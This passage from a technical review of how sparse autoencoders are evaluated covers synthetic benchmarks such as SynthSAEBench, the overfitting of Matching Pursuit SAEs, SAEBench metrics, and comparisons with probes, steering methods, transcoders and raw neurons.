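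Toy tests can also extend to larger models. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest inserting an identity matrix into a language model and checking whether the decomposition recovers it as a single high-rank part. This would give researchers one known mechanism among thousands of unknown ones, at the scale where they want to use these methods. However, the mechanism would be unusually simple, and the model would not have learned it.

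## Synthetic activations with known features

Researchers can generate activation vectors directly from a list of feature directions, without using a network. They then train an SAE on these vectors and check its latents against the list to see which are right. This avoids a problem with toy networks, which can solve their task in an unexpected way, so the list of expected parts may be wrong.

Early data sets of this kind were small. *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders* (Marks, Paren and colleagues, 2024) generated 512 features in 256 dimensions and tested whether agreement between two SAEs indicates that they have found the true features. The more closely a latent matched one in the other SAE, the more closely it tended to match a true feature, with a correlation of 0.625. But each SAE also had a cluster of about 5 or 15 latents, depending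 on the run, that matched latents in the other SAE well and the true features poorly.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a much larger standard data set, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. They wanted it to include the complications they expect in a language model, such as features that tend to occur together.

### How the generator works

Each feature $i$ has a direction $\mathbf{f}_i$ of length 1 and a firing probability $p_i$. The directions start out random, and a short optimization pushes them apart. Because there are far more features than dimensions, each direction still has an average cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its closest neighbour. The generator then produces each activation vector in five steps:

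1. It draws a number $g_i$ for each feature from a normal distribution. Each $g_i$ is a weighted sum of 25 random numbers that all features share, plus one of its own, so some features tend to have high values together.
2. Feature $i$ fires if $g_i$ is above a threshold that a normal variable exceeds with probability $p_i$. For a probability of 2.5 per cent, the threshold is 1.96.
3. Each firing feature gets a strength $a_i$ from another normal distribution, with negative values set to zero. The average strength falls from 5 for the most common features to 4 for the rarest.
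4. A hierarchy switches off every feature whose parent is not firing. If several children of one parent fire, the generator keeps one at random. It also makes a child stronger when its parent is stronger.
5. The activation vector is the weighted sum of the directions plus a constant offset:

$$\mathbf{x}=\sum_i a_i\,\mathbf{f}_i+\mathbf{b}$$

The firing probabilities follow a power law, from 0.4 for the most common feature to 0.0005 for the rarest. On average, 34 features fire at a time. The hierarchy has 128 trees. Each parent has four children, down to three levels below the root, which makes 128 × (1 + 4 + 16 + 64) = 10,880 features. The other 5,504 features are not in any tree.

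Since the hierarchy switches off many children, the generator raises their probabilities in advance. Suppose a child should fire on 5 per cent of inputs and its parent fires on 20 per cent, so the child has to fire on a quarter of the inputs where its parent fires. If it competes with three equally common siblings, the correction raises this probability from 25 to about 44 per cent. The child then fires on about 4.5 per cent of all inputs, slightly below the target.

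### Two scores for recovery

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) measures whether an SAE has learned the right directions. It takes the absolute cosine similarity between every latent's decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_j$ and every true direction, and pairs latents with features one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible. The score is the average over the pairs. With $L$ latents and $N$ features,

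$$\text{MCC}=\frac{1}{\min(L,N)}\sum_{(i,j)\,\text{paired}}\lvert\mathbf{d}_j^{\top}\mathbf{f}_i\rvert$$

The one-to-one rule prevents duplicates from inflating the score, because a second copy of a direction has to pair with a different feature. Dividing by the smaller of $L$ and $N$ lets an SAE with 4,096 latents score 1 by finding 4,096 of the features. A dictionary of random directions would score about 0.15.

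The firing F1 score measures whether latents activate on the right inputs. It treats each latent as a detector for the feature closest to it in direction. Suppose a feature is present on 100 inputs, and its latent activates on 120 inputs, including 90 of the right ones. The latent's precision is 90/120 = 0.75 and its recall is 90/100 = 0.9. F1 combines the two:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times 0.75\times 0.9}{0.75+0.9}\approx 0.82$$

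Several latents can share the same closest feature, so duplicate latents for an easily detected feature would raise the average F1. To account for this, a separate uniqueness score is calculated as the number of different features the latents match divided by the number of latents.

### Results for five SAE designs

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained L1, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit SAEs, each with 4,096 latents, on 200 million vectors. They tested L0 values from 15 to 45, with five seeds at each value. For the L1 and JumpReLU designs, which do not set L0 directly, a controller adjusted the sparsity penalty during training until L0 reached the target.

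Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1 but reconstructed the vectors poorly, as one would expect from their nested losses. Matching Pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction but scored poorly on feature recovery. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs scored similarly on every measure. Ranking the designs by explained variance would therefore have put Matching Pursuit first, even though Matryoshka SAEs recovered the features best.

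The best SAE, a Matryoshka SAE, reached an F1 of about 0.88. Logistic regression probes, which each learn to detect one feature from labelled examples, averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. A linear function can therefore detect these features from the vectors. However, the probes had a large advantage because they trained on the correct answers and each had its own tuned threshold. For the SAEs, a higher L0 raised recall but lowered precision.

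### How Matching Pursuit wins on its own proxy

An ordinary SAE computes all its latents at once from the original input. The Matching Pursuit SAE of Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, has no separate encoder and picks latents one at a time. It keeps track of the residual $\mathbf{r}_t$, the part of the input that it has not yet explained, which at the start is the whole input. At each step it picks the latent $l_t$ whose direction best matches the residual, and subtracts that latent's contribution:

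$$l_t=\arg\max_j\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\top}\mathbf{r}_t,\qquad \mathbf{r}_{t+1}=\mathbf{r}_t-(\mathbf{d}_{l_t}^{\top}\mathbf{r}_t)\,\mathbf{d}_{l_t}$$

The SAE's training loss is the squared length of the final residual. Each pick is therefore the one that most reduces the reconstruction error at that step, whether or not the corresponding feature is present.

A small example shows how these can differ. Suppose a dictionary has correct latents for three features, with directions (0.6, 0.8), (1, 0) and (0, −1). The input contains the first feature with strength 2, the second with strength 1, and none of the third, which gives (2.2, 1.6).

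| Step | Residual before | Latent picked | Strength | Squared error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2.2, 1.6) | (0.6, 0.8) | 2.6 | 0.64 |
| 2 | (0.64, −0.48) | (1, 0) | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| 3 | (0, −0.48) | (0, −1) | 0.48 | 0 |

The first strength is too high because the first two directions overlap, so the first latent also captures part of the second feature. The procedure doesn't lower this strength later, but uses the third latent to cancel the excess. The resulting reconstruction is perfect, but it uses a feature that is absent from the input. An ordinary encoder with the same directions would leave the third latent off, since the original input points away from that latent's direction.

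*High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) notes that recovering a sparse code with $k$ features in $k$ steps requires each step to pick a new, correct feature. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) warns that the method may also learn duplicates of strong features to fit noise.

Superposition increases how much a wrong pick reduces the error. If the residual is pure noise and the 4,096 latents have random directions, the best match in 768 dimensions has a cosine similarity of about 0.13 with the residual, so picking it removes about 1.7 per cent of the squared error. In 256 dimensions, the cosine is about 0.23 and the reduction about 5 per cent. Ten such picks would remove roughly 16 per cent of the error in 768 dimensions and 41 per cent in 256, though none would correspond to a real feature.

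Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested the effect of superposition by reducing the number of dimensions from 1,536 to 256 while keeping the 16,384 features and fixing L0 at 25. As superposition increased, explained variance fell for every design except Matching Pursuit, for which it rose even as MCC and F1 fell. They conclude that Matching Pursuit SAEs overfit superposition noise by using accidental overlaps between directions to improve reconstruction. They suggest that more expressive encoders in general may be prone to this, which would help explain why the simple encoders of ordinary SAEs are hard to outperform.

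*Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs* (Chanin, 2025) reports results on Gemma-2-2B that fit this account. Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed activations better than BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs with the same L0, but they were worse at detecting known concepts with a few latents and showed much more feature absorption. Chanin trained only a few SAEs and does not regard the analysis as rigorous.

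### A later test of the same explanation

Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) repeated the superposition experiment in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*. Chanin is also an author of this paper. The table gives the average MCC over three seeds for the original five designs.

| Dimensions | L1 | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | JumpReLU | Matching Pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
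| 1,536 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| 768 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| 256 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.68 |

Matching Pursuit's MCC fell by only about 0.03 from the least to the most crowded setting, where it was the highest of the five. This shows that Matching Pursuit can learn comparatively good directions under heavy superposition. It doesn't rule out overfitting, because MCC compares directions and not which latents activate. In the example above, all three directions were correct and the error was in which latents activated.

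The paper's own method, BeFOND, is stronger evidence that expressive encoders are not a problem in general. It too computes the latents for each input in repeated steps, but it can revise its earlier choices. Latents with overlapping directions suppress one another, so when one already explains part of the input, the others become less likely to activate for that part. BeFOND had an MCC of about 0.81 in both 1,536 and 768 dimensions, and the highest MCC throughout the experiment. In a separate test in 256 dimensions, adding the suppression raised its MCC from 0.28 to 0.69. Matching Pursuit may therefore do poorly because it chooses latents greedily and does not revise its choices, rather than because its encoder is expressive.

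### How neutral is the benchmark?

None of the five designs is trained to optimise MCC or F1, so the benchmark avoids the most obvious bias, but the properties of the data can still favour one design. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that such comparisons establish feature recovery only for data from the chosen generator.

The number of dimensions is one such choice. Vafaii and colleagues tested six sizes, and Matryoshka had the highest MCC of the original five designs at only two of them, 768 (the size used in the standard benchmark) and 1,024. JumpReLU had the highest MCC at three sizes and Matching Pursuit at one.

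The hierarchy may also help Matryoshka SAEs, whose nested losses suit data in which general features are more common than specific ones. The smallest nested dictionary in these SAEs had 128 latents, matching the number of trees. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka SAEs still led with a deeper hierarchy, but data with no hierarchy would test this concern better.

A different method, the Matching Pursuit SAE, did best when Costa and colleagues tested a different hierarchy. It had 11 parent features, three of which had three children each, for a total of 20 features. Parents and children were at right angles, while siblings could overlap. When the overlap was low or moderate, only Matching Pursuit recovered both the hierarchy and the relations between siblings. Matryoshka kept the hierarchy but distorted the siblings. Costa and colleagues designed Matching Pursuit for this kind of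 structure and say it may suit other kinds poorly.

The spread of firing strengths also affects how SAE designs rank. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso increased the standard deviation of the strengths from 0.5 to 10, L1 SAEs had the best MCC of all the designs, although they were among the weakest on the standard data. The researchers don't know why. The setting is extreme, since with a mean of 4 to 5 about a third of the strengths would be negative and become zero, but nobody knows how widely the strengths of a language model's features vary.

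Training settings can change the ranking even on the standard data. When Korznikov and colleagues ran four SAE designs on the benchmark with the settings from their own synthetic experiments, Matryoshka came last. At 20 active latents, MMCS was 0.31 for Matryoshka, 0.32 for BatchTopK, 0.44 for JumpReLU and 0.64 for TopK, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had not tested. MMCS does not require one-to-one matching, so its scores are not directly comparable with MCC scores, but that seems unlikely to explain a complete reversal of the ranking. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had tuned JumpReLU for the synthetic data and given Matryoshka a new auxiliary loss that reduced its number of dead latents.

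### A dictionary that is too small

The SAEs have a quarter as many latents as there are features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this size because they believe SAEs for language models always have fewer latents than the model has features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), which uses the benchmark to check other metrics, assumes that SAEs of this size learn roughly the 4,096 most common features.

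With a small dictionary, the true feature directions do not minimize reconstruction error. Suppose "dog" has a latent but its child "poodle" does not, and half of all dogs are poodles. If both features have strength 1 and are at right angles, the dog latent minimizes squared error when it points along the dog direction plus half the poodle direction. Its cosine similarity with the true dog direction is $1/\sqrt{1.25}\approx 0.89$, even if it activates on exactly the inputs that contain dogs.

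In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* (2026), Chanin measured how much this matters by training 4,096 decoder directions on the true activations, as if the encoder were perfect. The MCC was about 0.87, so the best Matryoshka SAE's 0.78 is closer to the practical limit than it looks. An SAE of this size would probably need a loss other than squared error to do much better than 0.87.

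### Whether it is a lower bound

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso present the benchmark as a lower-bound test. SAEs assume that features are linear directions, and the benchmark's features are linear by construction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that an SAE that fails under these conditions is very unlikely to work on a real language model. Passing would prove much less, because real features may not be linear directions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), for example, generates data from circles, spheres and other shapes, which have no single true direction to match.

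The argument that a method which fails on synthetic data will also fail on real activations assumes that the synthetic data is no harder in any way that matters. Superposition may make it harder. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the benchmark's overlap of 0.15 is roughly what a billion features would produce in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. But they calculate that in a model with 6,000 dimensions or more, even ten trillion features would have an average closest overlap below 0.1. A method that fails because of superposition noise might therefore do better on a larger model. The argument also doesn't show that a design that beats another on this data will do so on a language model.

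The paper's other argument for the benchmark is that it reproduces patterns already known from language models, including the strong results of Matryoshka SAEs despite their poor reconstruction and the gap between SAEs and supervised probes. This makes it more plausible that the synthetic data resemble real activations in the relevant ways. A stricter test is whether improvements found on the benchmark carry over to language models.

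So far, there is little evidence that improvements on the benchmark carry over to language models. Chanin had Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, search for better SAE designs on the benchmark with occasional guidance. Within about two days, it raised F1 from 0.88 to 0.97, level with the supervised probes, and MCC from 0.78 to 0.84. One of its changes used the remaining error to correct the encoder's first estimate once. With more than three corrections, explained variance rose but the latents matched the true features less well, much as with Matching Pursuit. On language models, the correction step failed at the strength that had worked best on the benchmark, and at lower strengths Chanin couldn't separate its effect from noise. He suspects that much of the gain comes from fitting this one synthetic data set, and plans to build a set of varied ones. Once researchers choose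 designs by their F1 and MCC on the benchmark, those scores are no longer an independent test of the designs.

### Methods that cannot take part

The benchmark supplies activation vectors but no network that computes them, so it can't be used to test most of the methods that researchers want to compare with SAEs. Parameter decomposition needs weights to split, a transcoder needs an MLP to imitate, and an end-to-end SAE needs later layers through which to pass its reconstruction. Without a network, researchers also can't measure cross-entropy degradation or any other effect on a model's output.

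Transcoders would have something to learn if a known function that maps one set of feature strengths to another were added. Parameter decomposition would still need weights that compute the function, and someone would have to decide which parts of those weights count as the function's true mechanisms.

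## Disputes over how to rank sparse autoencoders

Researchers at first ranked SAEs by how well they reconstruct activations at a given L0. This measure lost credibility in 2024 and 2025, when its rankings turned out to differ from those produced by other tests. The other tests also produced conflicting rankings, and simpler methods outperformed SAEs of every design on several practical tasks.

### The frontier claims of 2024

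In April 2024, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported that Gated SAEs had higher fidelity at a given L0 than L1-trained SAEs in all three language models they tested. In June, Gao and colleagues reported a similar gain for TopK SAEs, which roughly matched Gated SAEs on reconstruction error and preserved the model's output better. The lead of TopK SAEs over L1-trained SAEs grew with dictionary size. In July, Rajamanoharan and colleagues presented JumpReLU SAEs as equal to or better than both Gated and TopK SAEs.

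In each case, the design did well in a comparison run by its own developers. When Karvonen and colleagues later trained all these designs on identical data for SAEBench, TopK did better than JumpReLU at an L0 below 100. They used a smaller model and smaller dictionaries than the July comparison, so their result does not refute it, but the ranking of closely matched designs may depend on such details.

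The gain over L1-trained SAEs held up better. Cunningham and Conerly (2024) reproduced it for both Gated and TopK SAEs in *Circuits Updates*, a series of informal research notes from Anthropic, although they had spent less effort optimizing the new designs than the old one. They wanted to know whether the better curves came with worse latents. Anthropic had already abandoned a tanh sparsity penalty because it made latents harder to interpret, even though it improved L0 and fidelity.

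Cunningham and Conerly rated 100 latents by hand without knowing which SAE each came from. They used two five-point scales, one for how consistently a latent activated on a single pattern and one for how complex the pattern was. They found no discernible difference between the SAE designs. However, the ratings do not cover weaker activations, which had to be hidden because they look different in each design and would have revealed which SAE a latent came from.

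The designs did differ in how many latents were active often:

| SAE | L0 | Latents active on over 1% of tokens | Latents active on over 0.1% of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1-trained | 38 | 13 | 360 |
| Gated | 37 | 8 | 4,998 |
| TopK, 20 active | 20 | 54 | 2,855 |
| TopK, 50 active | 50 | 261 | 8,076 |

The L1-trained and Gated SAEs have almost the same L0, but the Gated SAE has 14 times as many latents active on more than one token in a thousand. Very frequent latents were a problem mainly at high L0. In a TopK SAE with 100 active latents per token, dozens of latents activated on more than a tenth of all tokens and seemed largely uninterpretable. Cunningham and Conerly recommended using the new designs at low L0, where the frequent latents made more sense.

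In August, Lindsey, Cunningham and Conerly (2024), also in *Circuits Updates*, described two automated tests of interpretability. In the contrastive test, a language model writes two sentences that are as similar as possible, except that only one involves a certain concept, such as the taste of coffee. If a latent activates on just one of them, a judge model must identify which one, using other texts that activate the latent. In the sort test, the judge sees texts that strongly activate each of two latents and must decide which latent a new text belongs to.

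Anthropic's team used these tests to compare six designs. All the newer designs did better than the L1-trained SAE, but the tests could not distinguish them from one another. The tanh penalty no longer produced worse latents than the other new designs, and the team attributed this to other changes in its SAE training.

This evidence was weaker than it seems because of how the team chose its metrics. It had many versions of the tests and kept three whose scores rose reliably as the L1-trained SAE's own loss fell. The team justified this by its experience that a lower loss usually means better latents. But this check would have excluded a test that measured something the loss misses.

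### No single best L0

Gao and colleagues warned in their TopK paper that a better sparsity-reconstruction frontier was not the real goal. They argued that the frontier becomes meaningless in the limit, giving the example of an infinitely large SAE with one active latent. They added other quality measures and found that raising L0 improved some and worsened others.

One measure used a program that searches for short token patterns predicting when a latent activates. These simple explanations became less accurate as L0 rose. Another measured how well the single best latent predicted the answer in each of 61 classification tasks, such as detecting sentiment. Its scores rose with L0 at first and then fell. According to the June *Circuits Updates*, the best scores in GPT-2 Small came at an L0 of 64 to 128.

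Gao and colleagues also measured how narrowly each latent affects the model's output. They removed one latent at a time and recorded the change $\Delta_i$ in the model's score for every token in its vocabulary, at the current position and later ones. The effective number of affected scores is

$$\frac{\big(\sum_i|\Delta_i|\big)^2}{\sum_i\Delta_i^2}$$

The measure equals 100 if 100 scores change by the same amount and the rest stay the same. By this measure, removing a latent affected 10 to 14 per cent of the scores, compared with 60 per cent for removing a single entry of the residual stream. The effects of removing a latent became narrower as L0 rose, but this trend reversed at an L0 of 512, which is close to the residual stream's 768 dimensions.

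Researchers therefore can't tell from a curve of error against L0 which L0 to choose. The choice depends on whether they want latents that have simple descriptions, match known concepts or have narrow effects.

### SAEBench

Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench to compare designs on many such measures. They trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs: L1-trained, Gated, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka and p-annealing, which gradually lowers the exponent of an Lp penalty during training. The dictionaries had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents, and L0 ranged from 20 to about 1,000. Most of the results come from a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, and some from the much smaller Pythia-160M. They trained every SAE on the same 500 million tokens in the same order.

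The table describes the eight metrics and indicates where Matryoshka SAEs scored best at an L0 of about 40 to 200.

| Metric | What it measures | Matryoshka best? |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model predicts text with the SAE's reconstruction in place | No |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can describe a latent and use the description to predict which texts activate it | No |
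| Sparse probing | Whether one, two or five latents are enough to detect a known concept | Yes |
| Feature absorption | How far specific latents take over the work of a general one | Yes |
| RAVEL | Whether changing latents can alter one fact about a thing without altering others | Yes |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes knowledge of dangerous biology and spares other knowledge | No |
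| Spurious correlation removal | Whether removing a few latents stops a classifier from using an unwanted cue | Yes |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether removing the latents for one class impairs the detection of that class only | Yes |

The absorption test uses the first letters of words as its concepts. A probe gives a direction for "starts with S", and the researchers measure how much each latent contributes along it. If the main S latents contribute 1 on the word "snake", and a latent specific to snakes contributes 3, the absorption score for that word is 3/(1 + 3) = 0.75.

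RAVEL tests whether researchers can change one fact about a city or Nobel laureate without changing others. For example, they copy some latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris". Ideally, the model then places Paris in Japan but still expects people there to speak French. A supervised method that learns its own directions for this task scored 0.87 out of 1, which gives an idea of what is achievable.

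Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier trained to identify professions from biographies in which profession and gender are correlated, so it relies partly on gender. The researchers zero out the SAE latents most related to gender, usually 20 of them. If this raises accuracy on balanced data from 60 to 75 per cent, and a classifier trained on balanced data reaches 90 per cent, the SAE has closed half the gap and scores 0.5.

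A researcher who looked only at reconstruction would have rejected Matryoshka, the design that was best at separating concepts. At an L0 below 100, it ranked fifth of the seven designs on loss recovered, while BatchTopK ranked first. Matryoshka was best on five other metrics, with margins of 30 to 40 per cent on absorption and spurious correlation removal.

Larger dictionaries improved loss recovered and automated interpretability for every design. But they made most designs worse on absorption and spurious correlation removal, probably because general latents split into narrower ones. Matryoshka SAEs, however, generally improved on spurious correlation removal and got only slightly worse on absorption.

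The advantage of Matryoshka SAEs often disappeared at an L0 above 200, and on spurious correlation removal it did not appear in Pythia-160M at all. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such a small model represents the test concepts too weakly. L1-trained SAEs, which had the worst loss recovered, were the best at detecting concepts with a single latent when L0 was above 200.

### Whether eight metrics are better than one

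None of the seven designs trains directly on the concept-based metrics, but these metrics are not equally neutral. The nested losses of Matryoshka SAEs are meant to prevent absorption, so a good absorption score mainly shows that the design works as intended. Matryoshka SAEs' lead on RAVEL is more informative because RAVEL tests something less closely related to absorption.

Counting wins is also misleading because some of the metrics overlap. Spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation both involve finding the latents for a concept, setting them to zero and measuring the effect on classifiers, so a design that wins on both has passed two similar tests. If the suite had instead contained three versions of automated interpretability, the same Matryoshka latents would have a less impressive record.

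The best L0 also depends on the metric. RAVEL and targeted probe perturbation gave their best scores at an L0 above 400, while a low L0 often improved human interpretability. Karvonen and colleagues recommend an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise and decline to combine the metrics into one score, because any weighting would be arbitrary. The supervised metrics also cover only concepts with labelled data, such as professions and spelling, so they involve only a small fraction of each SAE's latents.

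A broad suite of metrics adds more proxies, and someone still has to decide which of them matter. It is most useful for identifying a design that does well on one measure and badly on the rest, and for confirming a large lead on tests that work in different ways. It can't determine the order of closely matched designs. All of this assumes that each metric measures what its name suggests, which later work questioned.

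### Supervised dictionaries as a reference

Scoring only SAEs also doesn't show how good a dictionary could be. For a narrow task, researchers can find out by building a dictionary from labelled data. Makelov, Lange and Nanda did this in 2024 for a task in which GPT-2 Small has to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to" with "Mary". According to the June *Circuits Updates*, they labelled each prompt with three attributes (the name that appears twice, the name that appears once, and the order of the names) and learned directions for the values of each attribute.

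Every dictionary was judged by how well it approximates the activations, whether editing it changes the model's answer as intended, and how easy it is to interpret. The supervised dictionary did well on all three. SAEs trained on prompts from the task did worse, and SAEs trained on general text did worse still.

Researchers chose the three attributes, and a model might divide up the task differently. However, the dictionary's success at predicting and controlling the model's behaviour is evidence that GPT-2 Small uses something close to these attributes. The main limitation is that the method requires a task that people already understand, and SAEs are least necessary for such tasks.

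### Probing with and without SAEs

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) argues that if SAEs improve our understanding of models, they should help with a practical task where success is hard to fake. It tests this by training probes on the activations of Gemma-2-9B for 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page. An SAE probe applies logistic regression to the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differs most between the two classes, while an ordinary probe uses the model's activations directly.

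To avoid choosing methods by their test results, they simulated a researcher choosing among five ordinary methods, including logistic regression, by performance on validation data. They then added SAE probes and checked whether the chosen method did better on test data. With plenty of balanced data, the researcher chose an SAE probe in 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Adding SAE probes also did not help when training examples were scarce or one class was rare. When some labels were wrong or the test data differed from the training data, logistic regression did better on average than an SAE probe.

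An SAE probe can fail on unfamiliar data. For example, one latent detected the phrase "living room" in English with a score of 0.99, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the researchers translated the prompts into French, the score fell to 0.64 because the latent did not respond to the French phrase.

Kantamneni and colleagues also examined an earlier report from Anthropic that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones. When their SAE probes could use latents from every token but the ordinary probes could use only the last token, the SAE probes did better on 19.6 per cent of datasets. That share fell to 8.7 per cent after they gave the ordinary probes a better way to combine tokens, so much of the apparent advantage had come from a weak baseline.

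One result was more favourable to SAEs. In a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a latent for ungrammatical text did not match many of the labels. By majority vote, three large language models classified about a quarter of the labels as wrong. The latent was considerably more accurate than logistic regression on the mislabelled sentences but about as accurate overall, so it must have been less accurate on the correctly labelled ones. The researchers also found that logistic regression could have revealed the labelling problem.

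The same tasks were used to compare eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. SAEs with a higher L0 also made better probes, so the sparsity researchers had aimed for was a disadvantage on these tasks.

An SAE's latents can be correct even if a probe trained on them loses to logistic regression. Logistic regression can use any direction in the activations, including one that combines hundreds of features, whereas the SAE probe is limited to a few latents and an imperfect reconstruction. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even the model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage. The result is stronger evidence about whether SAEs are useful for probing than about whether they find real parts of the network.

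In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had developed Gated and JumpReLU SAEs, announced that it was giving SAE research a lower priority. The decision was based partly on its own experiments, in which ordinary linear probes were better than SAE probes at detecting harmful intent in prompts unlike the training data. The team still thought SAEs could help researchers explore a model when they don't know in advance what to look for, a use that none of these probing experiments tests.

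### Steering and the replies to AxBench

Latents are also used for steering, which means changing a model's activations while it writes so that a chosen concept appears in the text. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs with other steering methods on two sizes of Gemma 2. They took 500 concepts for each of four layers from existing descriptions of SAE latents. The supervised methods learned each concept from 144 examples written by language models, while the SAE used the latent with that description.

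A language model gave each steered response three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is low if any one rating is low. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but a fluent response about the right concept that ignores the instruction scores 0. Asking the model to include the concept worked best for steering, followed by finetuning. SAEs were not competitive at steering or at a separate task, detecting concepts. They did worse on both than a simple method that subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it.

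Critics replied that Wu and colleagues had used the wrong latents. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) found that most latents either respond to a concept in the input or promote it in the output, and that few do both. A description based on the texts that activate a latent can therefore be correct even if the latent is useless for steering. The researchers then filtered out latents that had little effect on the output. With the remaining latents, SAEs outperformed the other methods that edit activations when tested at one layer of the larger model, and reached 90.7 per cent of the best method's score at another layer.

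Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, went further and replaced the descriptions by matching latents to tags that users had put on online forum posts, such as "baseball". They kept only latents with a strong effect on the output and tuned the steering strength separately for each, whereas Wu and colleagues had used one setting for all. SAEs then came close to LoRA, the finetuning method, but not to prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen call prompting a somewhat unfair baseline, since developers train these models to follow instructions. This objection is reasonable if the aim is to study the model's internal parts, but not if it is to control the model.

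*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that picking the latents most correlated with a behaviour does not give the best steering. Because a concept may be split among several latents, the paper suggests including the others that represent parts of it.

These replies and AxBench address different questions. Wu and colleagues started with a concept and tested whether the latent whose description matched it could produce it. Jørgensen and Hansen kept at most 50 of the best matches between latents and tags, so concepts without a suitable latent dropped out of the test. They also took LoRA's score from AxBench, which used other concepts. Their result is good evidence that some latents steer well, but it doesn't show that an SAE will contain a good latent for whatever concept a researcher chooses. Their method also requires labelled data, and one of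 the main attractions of SAEs was that they didn't need labels.

### Transcoders against SAEs

If SAEs do poorly by outside standards, another kind of sparse dictionary might do better. In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs and transcoders on the same MLPs with the same data. The SAEs reconstructed the MLPs' outputs, and both kinds of dictionary had a fixed number of active latents.

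They also introduced the skip transcoder, which adds a linear map $W_{\text{skip}}$ that bypasses the latents:

$$f(\mathbf{x})=W_2\,\text{TopK}(W_1\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{b}_1)+W_{\text{skip}}\,\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{b}_2$$

A language model described a latent and then, in response to a separate prompt, used the description to predict which texts activate the latent. The table gives the accuracy of these predictions, which measures interpretability, and the percentage increase in cross-entropy.

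| Model | Measure | SAE | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, 32 active | Detection accuracy | 70.2% | 78.7% | 80.9% |
| | Cross-entropy increase | 1.10% | 1.23% | 0.73% |
| Pythia-160M, 64 active | Detection accuracy | 67.2% | 77.5% | 81.1% |
| | Cross-entropy increase | 0.79% | 1.46% | 0.59% |
| Gemma-2-2B, 32 active | Detection accuracy | 75.8% | – | 79.6% |
| | Cross-entropy increase | 1.60% | – | 0.53% |

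Ordinary transcoders had more interpretable latents than SAEs, but in these runs they harmed the model's predictions more. Only skip transcoders did better than SAEs on both measures. But L0 doesn't count the skip connection, which is active on every input. In Pythia-160M, whose residual stream has 768 entries, the skip connection has 768 × 768 = 589,824 weights, 12 times as many as 32 active latents with 1,536 weights each. A single linear map may be easier to understand than one would expect from its number of weights. However, the interpretability score covers only the latents, and Paulo and colleagues leave analyzing the map to future work.

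Transcoders may also score higher on interpretability because their latents respond to the MLP's input, while SAE latents respond to its output, and patterns in the input may be easier to describe. Training another SAE on the MLP's input would test this. Transcoders and SAEs performed similarly on sparse probing and absorption. Paulo and colleagues recommend transcoders over SAEs trained on MLP outputs, based mainly on automated interpretability scores and, for the skip version, cross-entropy.

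### The network's own neurons

An MLP already has the same form as a transcoder, with neurons in place of latents. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore ran the SAEBench metrics on neurons as well. They tested the unmodified MLP and a version that keeps only the ten most active neurons on each token. These are some of the results for a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B:

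| Measure | SAE | Transcoder | All neurons | Top ten neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.699 | 0.637 | 1.000 | 0.160 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.782 | 0.790 | 0.710 | 0.772 |
| Sparse probing | 0.846 | 0.854 | 0.827 | 0.768 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.170 | 0.104 | 0.041 | 0.045 |
| Absorption (lower is better) | 0.087 | 0.025 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Ye and colleagues conclude that SAEs and transcoders have only a limited advantage. The scores for automated interpretability and sparse probing are close. Neurons show almost no absorption, but a layer with random weights scores nearly as well on that metric. SAEs have their clearest advantage in spurious correlation removal, but Ye and colleagues found this metric highly unstable.

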